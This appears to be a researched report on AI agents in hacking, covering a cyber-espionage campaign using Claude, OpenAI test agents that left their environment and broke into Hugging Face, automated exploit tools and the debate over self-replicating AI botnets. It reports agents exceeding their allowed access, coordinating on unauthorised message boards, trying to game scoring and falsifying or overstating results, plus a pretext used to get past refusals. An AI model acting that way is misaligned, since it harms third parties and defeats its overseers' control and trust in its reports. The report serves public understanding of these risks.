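ARTEMIS could investigate several machines at once, while one professional noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. But ARTEMIS was bad at tasks that needed a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over Windows machines through a graphical remote-control page. ARTEMIS missed this and reported minor faults in the page instead. It also reported that default passwords had worked when the site had only sent it back to the log-in page. Working in text did help ARTEMIS get into one old server, which the professionals gave up on when modern browsers would not open it.

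This was a contest to find many separate flaws, which is a different skill from completing one long attack. The best professionals were more likely to use a flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. The contest also compared only one run of each version of ARTEMIS with ten people, and it used models from 2025.

### Tests with defenders

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so even the most realistic comparison didn't include defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

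*ExploitGym* (Zhun Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could turn known flaws into working attacks. The agents sometimes succeeded even with widely used defences switched on. Passive defences like these, which are built into software, make an attack harder. A person actively defending the network can also investigate a failed attempt, change the passwords and disconnect the machine.

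AISI said in April that it would build ranges that are monitored and where people or systems respond to attacks in real time. By late November 2026, its blog listed no results from such a range.

In the closest published test, *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026), AISI tested several models on a copy of its own cloud research platform, with the same detection systems but no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach information that researcher should not see. One model found a route into other users' work that nobody at AISI had known about. It took five separate steps and cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

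One basic commercial alert system detected nothing the agents did, while a more advanced system flagged some of their behaviour as abnormal, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other identities. Such repeated attempts are not penalised in The Last Ones. AISI describes no effort by defenders to stop the agents during the exercise, so the results show that monitoring can detect some of an agent's activity, but not whether anyone would have reacted in time.

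## AI agents in real networks: espionage in 2025 and Hugging Face in 2026

In a real network, somebody may notice an attack and react. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. It investigated for ten days, banned the hackers' accounts as it found them and warned the organisations affected. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and said the Chinese state sponsored it, but did not publish its reasons. Most of what outsiders know about the campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

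### What Claude did and what people decided

The hackers connected Claude to ordinary, freely available security tools and divided each attack into small tasks for many copies of the model. A person specified the target. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the hackers claimed they worked for security firms and were doing defensive tests. Claude then scanned the target, listed its services, looked for a vulnerability, and wrote and tested an exploit. It reported what it had found, and a person decided whether to go ahead.

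Once inside, Claude collected credentials, tested them on other systems and worked out which accounts gave access to what. Human operators had to approve using those credentials for lateral movement. Claude also searched databases and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy, but a person made the final choice of what to take.

Anthropic estimates that getting from the first scan to a foothold inside the network took one to four hours of Claude's work and two to ten minutes of a person's. Extracting a database took about two to six hours of Claude's work and five to twenty minutes of a person's. Each attack needed so little human attention that the group could run several at once.

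The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, about one attempt in seven worked, though the bans may have stopped some attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Claude also slowed the attackers by frequently overstating its findings and occasionally making them up. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS, the Stanford-led team's agent, similarly reported that failed log-ins had succeeded.

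### The disputed 80 to 90%

Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, based on the speed, number and pattern of the requests. It did not explain what it had counted, and the figure depends heavily on that. Counting actions is a poor measure of autonomy, because even a simple program that tries ten thousand passwords would be credited with nearly all the work. In Anthropic's two examples, people supplied between 1% and 14% of the time, but they made nearly all the decisions about whom to attack, when to break in and what to steal.

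Outside researchers objected as soon as the report came out. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without evidence anyone could verify. Anthropic published none of the internet addresses, fingerprints of malicious files and other traces that reports on hacking groups usually list so that companies can look for them in their own records. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much out of models that gave everyone else flattery, refusals and nonsense. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, pointed out that the attackers had invented nothing.

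Anthropic had already said that it notified the authorities and industry partners and shared information with victims where appropriate, so a few people outside the company could check parts of its account. The day after publishing its public summary, it corrected the peak request rate from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several a second. The mistake matters because the report uses the request rate as proof of autonomy.

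Tentler's doubt about what the models could do looks less justified now that newer ones have completed long attacks in AISI's tests, but the complaint about missing evidence still stands. In March 2026, Mandiant still did not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

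Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Some of the agents left their test environment and, though nobody had told them to, broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some.

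OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records, and their report is the best source for how many agents took part. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 used a shared message board that nobody had authorised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack.

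Most of these agents had tasks they could not do. The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat.

Within hours the agents could produce the secret text that counted as proof of success. They didn't submit it because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had obtained it. METR understands that OpenAI never implemented such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

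The timeline below combines the accounts of OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face. The two clock times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and some unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and takes it offline |
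| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up the main message board, and more than 50 join within a few hours |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later traced |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds join the attack |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access, but many of their runs end and activity falls |
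| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action, after Hugging Face cuts off their network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents did it |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The clock times come from Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the company's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. That is an average of one every 22 seconds over the whole period, although most fell within a single day. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the investigators' estimate that the agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure.

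The attack sped up when agents shared what they had learned. After finding the credentials, they spent the rest of 10 July asking for access to private datasets and dealing with technical problems. Early the next day, one agent found a way to make a server disclose data it shouldn't, and another repeated it and posted the result. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing and joined in. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one part of the system to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours.

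Karnofsky's worry about millions of AI copies is based on how many there would be. At Hugging Face, the copies also helped each other. METR thinks the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, would probably not have reached. But the copies duplicated work and got into conflicts, and METR finds it hard to tell how much of their coordination was useful.

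### What the agents reached and what slowed them

The agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and took full control of at least one machine. They gained administrator access to one cluster, a group of machines that a company manages together, and showed that they could start programs on a second cluster. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also collected keys and passwords for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging service.

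They changed one of the private repositories, but the change never reached production. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Millions of people download software and models from sites like Hugging Face, so tampering could have done far more damage than theft.

Ordinary access limits stopped some agents. One that had taken over a worker tried to read more of the company's secrets but failed because the worker's account lacked the necessary rights. The biggest setback came early on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at once for reasons METR does not know. These included the runs of every main coordinator that METR could identify. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scoring. Hugging Face's security team cut off the remaining access the next day.

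It is therefore hard to say how far the agents would have got if their runs had continued. OpenAI describes the systems of its victim, Hugging Face, as "hardened", but the company's business includes processing files that strangers upload, which gives an attacker more opportunities than most company networks do.

### Who noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, largely with its own AI tools. The attack had peaked on a Saturday, like the British Library lockout. Hugging Face then closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected systems, replaced credentials and told law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

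On 17 July, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert went off about other agents inside OpenAI's systems, whose activity had played no part in the attack. While investigating, OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two after the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

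OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. After an alert on 27 June, OpenAI staff investigated and then let the activity continue, as British Library staff had done after an alert there. On 5 July the responders found a serious break-in, but the leaders handling it did not grasp that agents were working together, and the tests restarted two days later.

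Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it acted quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Staff also disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

METR's independence had limits. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records that METR examined dated from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the early warnings in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important was removed without a note. With more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyze, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. About 7% of the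 transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents.

OpenAI reports that when it repeated the test with the instructions and software its customers get, agents were over a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems. Those experiments were preliminary, and METR did not check them. They are relevant to the safety of OpenAI's products but are little evidence of how hard Hugging Face was to hack, because a criminal who had such a model would leave the safeguards off.

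### Patches turned into attacks

On 17 November 2026 Google reported that criminals had automated another part of hacking, turning security updates into exploits. Its investigators had found a system called exploit_agent running on a server left open to the internet. The system compared popular web applications before and after each security update, looked for the flaw it had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it at websites that had not yet updated. It ran round the clock and used several AI models, some of them on the operator's own computers.

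Google said it had not previously seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop". Outside those two steps, a person still built the system and presumably decided what to do with the results. According to Help Net Security, the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in one file were in Russian, and one described exploit_agent as a "pilot", so it may have been an experiment.

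The server also held data stolen from victims. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not give the number of victims or show that any of the system's exploits had obtained the data. The data could instead have been stolen using password-guessing scripts, which were on the same server. Google's evidence shows that someone built and ran a fully automatic attacker, but not how often it broke in.

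Working from patches is also easier than finding unknown flaws, or zero-days, which may require searching the whole program. With a patch, the model has to read only the old code, the new code and the maker's notes on what changed. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described a zero-day exploit that the company believes criminals developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it widely, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack.

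### ARTEX and "trade stealth for velocity"

On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) describes how it works. The operator types in a target and a goal. ARTEX divides the goal into tasks for several AI agents, which use existing security tools, look at the results and choose what to try next. ARTEX has no model of its own and uses the one the operator chooses.

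A developer called Autumn-27 released the program in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October because of the abuse, but other people had already copied it. In November the security company Check Point found 1,608 ARTEX control panels that anyone on the internet could reach.

Google says that tools of this kind "trade stealth for velocity". A careful intruder avoids notice by sending few requests, imitating the staff's normal behaviour and waiting between steps. An agent framework tries one thing after another as fast as it can, which gets more done per hour but leaves unusual traffic and recognisable pieces of code for defenders to notice. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports the FBI's view that ARTEX's noisy traffic may set off alarms, but that its speed leaves defenders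 little time to respond. Some attacks took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access.

Whether three hours is fast enough depends on how quickly the defenders respond. Capita aimed to respond within one hour, which would have been in time, but it took 58 hours.

Noise matters much less to an attacker with plenty of other targets. The clumsiest agent in the earlier arithmetic failed about four times in five once defenders could react. Against 200 similar networks, it would still break into about 40. In the cases with published numbers, real attackers using ARTEX have succeeded less often. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that a Chinese espionage group called Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine, or about 4%.

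In another campaign, attackers targeted customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup through a supply-chain compromise, meaning that they used a supplier to reach the organisations that rely on it. Infosecurity Magazine says this enabled access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) more cautiously describes these as attempted sign-ins. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that the attackers had compromised, about 7%. Both success rates are minimums, because some victims may not have been found.

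The tool also lets very small groups attack large institutions. Someone used ARTEX with Claude Code to attack three of South Korea's biggest banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. The security company CrowdStrike thinks the culprit was probably a 26-year-old in China (Phillips, 2026, *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*). In a separate Korean case, police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The attacks, mostly carried out with ARTEX, yielded about 8.2 million records.

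These attackers don't need the best models. The FBI found that they mostly used cheap Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, which did not refuse as long as the attacker described the work as penetration testing. Others use stolen accounts, and Help Net Security reports cases in which intruders ran up more than $100,000 a day in AI charges at a victim's expense.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

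Late on Thursday 26 November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, detected an intrusion attempt. It took several services offline as a precaution but kept paying people as normal. On Saturday it confirmed a deliberate attack, "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems", according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The department had found no evidence that anyone had taken personal data.

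Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, and used the attack to argue for keeping humans in control of AI. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) stresses that the government had not identified the tools or methods, and that his assessment was not a completed forensic finding. Investigators may have told him more than he could repeat, but the only public evidence that AI was involved is his cautious remark, made four days after the department noticed the attack.

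The remark is plausible because the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some of these attacks knocked services offline or gave attackers access they could use later. But the trend doesn't show who attacked the DWP or what tools they used.

### Speed, novelty, human help and detection

| | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face | exploit_agent and ARTEX |
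|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One to four hours from first scan to foothold, in Anthropic's example | Just over a day from finding credentials to running commands, then under 13 hours to administrator-level access | Under three hours to privileged access in some ARTEX attacks; no published time for exploit_agent |
| Novelty of method | Ordinary tools | Previously unknown vulnerabilities, and agents sharing discoveries | Mostly known flaws and existing tools |
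| Human help | People chose targets and approved the main steps | Nobody directed the attack | ARTEX operators set the target and goal; exploit_agent wrote and launched exploits by itself |
| Detection | Anthropic noticed the misuse of Claude | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion | Google and Check Point found exposed servers; ARTEX also makes noisy traffic |

The speeds are not that remarkable, since Capita's attacker gained administrator rights in under five hours in 2023, before AI agents could have been much help. The agents do more to reduce the attacker's own working time than to speed up the break-in. At ten minutes of attention per break-in, one person could supervise dozens of attacks in a working day if the agents' reports were reliable enough to act on.

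The agents at Hugging Face were the most inventive, although they had the least reason to be in the network they entered. Criminals and spies have mostly used methods that defenders already know. The NCSC found that the attacks it had seen since September exploited old weaknesses and did nothing that an ordinary attacker couldn't do, but were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Prompt patching, a second check at log-in and limits on what each account can do therefore still work. An organisation that has neglected these defences can no longer count on attackers being too busy to find it.

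People were involved in every deliberate attack. GTG-1002's operators approved each step partly because Claude's claims needed checking. Spies also have reason to be careful, because one clumsy action can expose an operation that took months to prepare, whereas a criminal with hundreds of other targets can let the agent make mistakes.

Attackers who use an AI model on a company's servers also take a risk that human hackers never had, because the company can see what they are doing. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 that way and could ban its accounts. No company can monitor or ban someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines, as exploit_agent's operator may have done.

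Investigators also learned much of what they know from the attackers' carelessness. Google could study exploit_agent because its operator had left the server open, and Check Point read the databases of ten ARTEX users who had misconfigured their systems. Attackers who were more careful, or whose agents were harder to detect, would be missing from these accounts.

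## Could AI agents take over the internet? A 2026 warning and the replies

On 12 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down. In its most disputed sentence, he worried that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm like OpenAI's could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*).

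Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* reports that Amodei thinks people are wrong to dismiss the Hugging Face attack just because it did little harm. He thinks a swarm with "greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment" could have been catastrophic (a misaligned AI pursues something its makers did not intend). He was describing what a swarm might become able to do, not predicting that one would do it. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied within hours, agreeing with him about slowing down and letting in outside evaluators but not mentioning a botnet.

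Amodei gave few details of how a takeover would work. The swarm would have to get into very different kinds of systems, stay there, find computing power to run on, coordinate its attacks, and survive once people fought back. Most of the experts who replied had one or two of these needs in mind. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, and Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, collected their views within a week of the essay:

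| Expert | Employer or background | View |
|---|---|---|
| Ciaran Martin | University of Oxford; first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Not a credible warning, because it doesn't explain how the attack would work |
| Matt Tait | Formerly at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency | The best models can run only in data centres |
| Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade | SentinelOne, a security software company | The recent incidents are serious, but the doom arguments built on them don't add up |
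| Numa Dhamani | iVerify, a phone security company | Nearly impossible and very expensive |
| Rob T. Lee | SANS Institute, which trains security staff | AI agents need models and computing power, which gives defenders a hold on them |
| Greg Notch | Expel, which monitors customers' networks for intruders | Far-fetched |
| Rahul Madduluri | Doppel, which protects companies from impersonation | Swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage |
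| Jack Nelson | Ivanti, which sells IT management software | A swarm doesn't have to be perfect to be dangerous |

Most of them work for companies that sell security. These companies gain when customers fear attacks, but also when customers trust the usual defences, so it's hard to say which way their jobs would bias them. Martin and Lee are not fully independent of each other, since Martin was running a SANS programme for security chiefs in 2025.

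### Getting into very different systems

Criminals have built large botnets for years without AI. Mirai, malware that hijacked cameras and other household devices in 2016, infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an explainer on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives these figures and describes a newer case. In March 2026 the US, Germany and Canada acted together against four botnets that had infected over 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. Their operators rented them out and launched hundreds of thousands of attacks that flooded websites with traffic.

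The internet connects well over ten billion devices, so the three million in those four botnets were fewer than one in 3,000. They were also mostly easy to hack. Dhamani objects that the internet is a patchwork of separate networks and technologies, with no single weakness that would let an attacker into all of them. Slammer could infect only machines running one Microsoft database program, and Mirai depended on default passwords and on exploits that somebody had prepared for particular devices.

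An AI agent might get around this by working out a separate attack for each machine it meets. In 2026, researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow built a prototype of such a worm, which they ran only on an isolated network. According to CleverHans Lab, a language model small enough for a single graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models) plans the attack on each new target, and infected machines too weak to run the model send their queries to infected machines that can. In early August, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 467* that self-replicating AI viruses "are here" (Clark, 2026), so the company's leaders knew about this worm weeks before Amodei's essay.

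Agents' ability to adapt to unfamiliar devices weakens Dhamani's objection but doesn't answer it. Even a clever agent needs a weakness to exploit in each machine, and cheap cameras have many more weaknesses than a bank's payment system. The AI Security Institute's test networks were undefended, so we can't tell from those tests how well agents would do against a bank.

Madduluri says agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to cause damage around the world, because the providers' customers already trust their updates. Russian military hackers did this without AI in 2017, when they hid the NotPetya malware in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. The White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. In May 2026 somebody uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a site from which programmers download ready-made code. Researchers blame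 OpenAI's agents, though RubyGems had not confirmed this by mid-September. But even NotPetya did at most a twentieth of the damage that Amodei has in mind, and it did not give anyone control of the machines it wrecked.

### A terabyte of memory

Tait objected that advanced models need specialised machines that are in effect supercomputers and exist almost only in data centres. He saw "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models extracting themselves and running in the wild. He was replying to the kind of claim made by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic over safety. Coxon told CBS News that humans could not unplug an advanced model once it had escaped, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers.

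The sizes of the closed models are secret, but the arithmetic is easy for a large open-weight one. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training sets. Suppose there are a trillion of them and each takes up 8 bits, or one byte:

10^12 parameters × 1 byte = 10^12 bytes, or about 1,000 GB

1,000 GB ÷ 16 GB ≈ 63

The one-terabyte model would fill the memory of about 63 computers with 16 GB each. It would need more in practice, because each computer also has to run its operating system. The Slammer worm fitted into one packet of 404 bytes, whereas uploading a terabyte at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours, and most homes upload more slowly.

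Running a model spread over 63 strangers' computers would also be painful. Its layers do their calculations one after another, so each new token has to pass through every computer in turn. If each hop over the internet takes 30 milliseconds, a token takes about two seconds, and a page of text takes over 20 minutes. The whole thing also stops when anybody turns off a computer. If each one is available 99% of the time, the chance that all 63 are available at a given moment is

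0.99^63 ≈ 0.53

Spare copies of each part would help, at the price of still more computers.

This is a good argument against a giant model running on home computers, but it doesn't rule out a botnet that an AI controls from somewhere else. Each camera in the Mirai botnet only ran a small program that waited for commands. A model on one powerful machine could write the exploits and send the commands, while the infected devices ran ordinary malware. An attacker could also use a smaller model.

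### Fifteen television boxes

Anthropic published the fullest defence of Amodei's warning a month after his essay. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) says it appears to be the first attempt to explain how such a botnet might arise. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) presents it as an answer to critics who had said that models were too big to move and could not find enough computing power.

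Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, considered models with up to 30 billion parameters. To copy itself, such a model has to find a device, gain the ability to run code on it, copy its parameters there, get them running, and start again from the new device. The team tested parts of this cycle separately.

In one test, they linked 15 off-brand Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran one copy of Google's Gemma 4 26B across all of them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the speed as 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. The AI Security Institute allows an agent up to 100 million tokens for one attack on its simulated company network, which would take eight years at the boxes' speed. The comparison is a little unfair, because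 much of that total is probably text the model reads, which is faster than writing. Breaking into a television box is also far easier than breaking into a company. Still, a model this slow could not attack anything difficult.

In another test, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up a working AI model on eight of nine kinds of hardware, from hobbyists' boards to data-centre chips. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, depending on the test, when it could leave notes for the next copy. Mirai's developers, by contrast, had to prepare for each kind of device in advance. But Qwen was installing software on machines it could already use, which is much easier than breaking into them.

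The most complete test used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. Each had left a debugging port open, so anyone could connect without a password. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, on them instead of copying itself. No other open-weight model completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

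The only model that could do the whole job was too big for the devices. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. That is an extrapolation, and GLM-5.2's level means success against simulated devices with a port left open. Such open ports are common enough, though. Some of the cheapest television boxes leave the factory with the same port open, and a botnet called Kimwolf has already exploited them.

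The team also estimated what an AI could do with a botnet the size of Kimwolf. The botnet could hold about 133,000 copies of a small model, but its total computing power would equal at most about 40 H100s, a chip that AI companies buy by the tens of thousands. More than 3,000 copies would therefore have to share the equivalent of one H100. Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions of copies is based on the computing power of a company that trains frontier models.

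Zhou and Freeman expect such a network to take days to double in size. Just setting up the next copy took 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 for the larger. If the network doubled every three days, it would grow from one device to a million in about two months. The same growth would take three minutes at Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Two months is long enough for defenders to notice and respond, although owners of cheap television boxes tend not to install updates.

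The post did not persuade Martin, who called it an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026). Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because a program that improvises its way into new devices could be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was worth considering after the summer's incidents but warned against treating it as a prediction. The threat is less new than it seems, according to Bonifacic (*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, 2026).

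### Rented servers and stolen accounts

A bigger model needs better hardware, but one server can be enough. A server with eight of the newer AI chips has about a terabyte of memory, which is enough for the trillion-parameter model above, and cloud companies rent such servers by the hour. Tait is right that these machines are in data centres, but criminals can rent space in a data centre like anyone else. They also don't need to extract a secret model from Anthropic, because they can download an open-weight one.

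Lee accepts that attackers can do this but thinks it gives defenders an advantage. A traditional botnet costs almost nothing to run because its victims supply the electricity, but an AI swarm needs a model and hardware to run it on. Attackers either use a company's model and risk a ban, or run an open-weight model and pay for the computing power. "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," Lee told Sabin.

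Criminals can run AI at someone else's expense by breaking into a company's cloud account and using its AI services or chips, which the industry calls LLMjacking. The worst losses reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse, according to Help Net Security's summary of Google's November report. That amount would pay for nearly 12,000 full attempts on the AI Security Institute's network by Claude Opus 4.6, at $85 each. Thieves also resell access on underground sites for between 10 cents and $25 per million tokens, so attackers don't have to steal it themselves.

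One botnet in the report used leaked credentials to make millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before somebody revoked the credentials. This supports Lee because revoking access worked, but it also counts against him because it took a day, and an attacker with a list of stolen accounts can move on to the next. An agent could in principle steal accounts itself. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Zhou and Freeman considered this possibility and also imagined an AI worm covering its costs by selling its services on a freelancing site.

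None of these arrangements gives an attacker everything Amodei's warning requires. A swarm running on rented servers or stolen accounts can be very capable, but the companies that own the hardware can switch it off once they find it. A swarm running on hijacked television boxes has no central off switch, but for now it is slow and not very capable. Anthropic suggests that a small model could overcome these limits by breaking into data centres for more computing power, but did not test this in its experiments.

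### Staying in and fighting back

Martin's criticism in September covered more of the plan than Tait's. He said Amodei had not explained how the agents would exploit so many systems, how the botnet would persist, or how it would escape the police. Notch similarly complained that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they never have to explain how they would work.

Persistence is harder than infection. Mirai lived only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it, although the device could catch it again within minutes if the password hadn't changed. A model with several gigabytes of parameters would have to store them somewhere permanent or download them again after every restart. In RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI models could replicate on their own, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues treated long-term persistence as a separate skill from obtaining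 resources, stealing a model's parameters and running them on new machines. None of the five models they tested was then a credible threat, though all those models are now old. In a later experiment by Palisade Research, described in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, agents hacked deliberately vulnerable machines, copied their own parameters across and started working replicas that could continue the attack. Experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals using AI agents than about an AI spreading by itself.

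There is better evidence that agents can coordinate. Before the Hugging Face attack, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems had used an old German programmers' wiki as a noticeboard. They were meant to have read-only access to the internet, but the wiki let visitors edit pages through a kind of web request the agents could still make. They left roughly 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, and researchers have since found at least ten other sites that OpenAI's agents used the same way. Police often disable a botnet by seizing the servers that send out its orders. Messages scattered across forgotten websites would be harder to seize, but investigators can read them, as they did here.

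The agents on the wiki and at Hugging Face had an easier task than a botnet would, because OpenAI was supplying their computing power. The Hugging Face attack slowed when many of their runs ended, and OpenAI could shut down the rest. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA who now works for the security company Merlin Group, thinks companies can do a lot to prevent a repeat by limiting what agents may do and watching for odd behaviour. Those measures would make the agents slower and less useful, which he regards as a familiar trade-off in security.

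A botnet becomes easier to detect as it grows. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that an AI worm must choose between speed and stealth, because sending gigabytes of parameters to household devices produces unusual traffic. Internet providers could block the ports it uses; many sites blocked Slammer's port within an hour. A botnet also needs a working internet to spread and pass on orders, so one that did too much damage would hinder itself, as Slammer did.

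The action against the four botnets in March shows that governments can take on networks of millions of devices, although these had grown that large before anyone stopped them. The botnets had human operators, whom the police could identify and whose servers they could seize. Nobody has yet had to clear out a botnet that rewrites its own attacks, so Amodei's fear and Martin's confidence about the response are both untested.

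### What the NCSC expects

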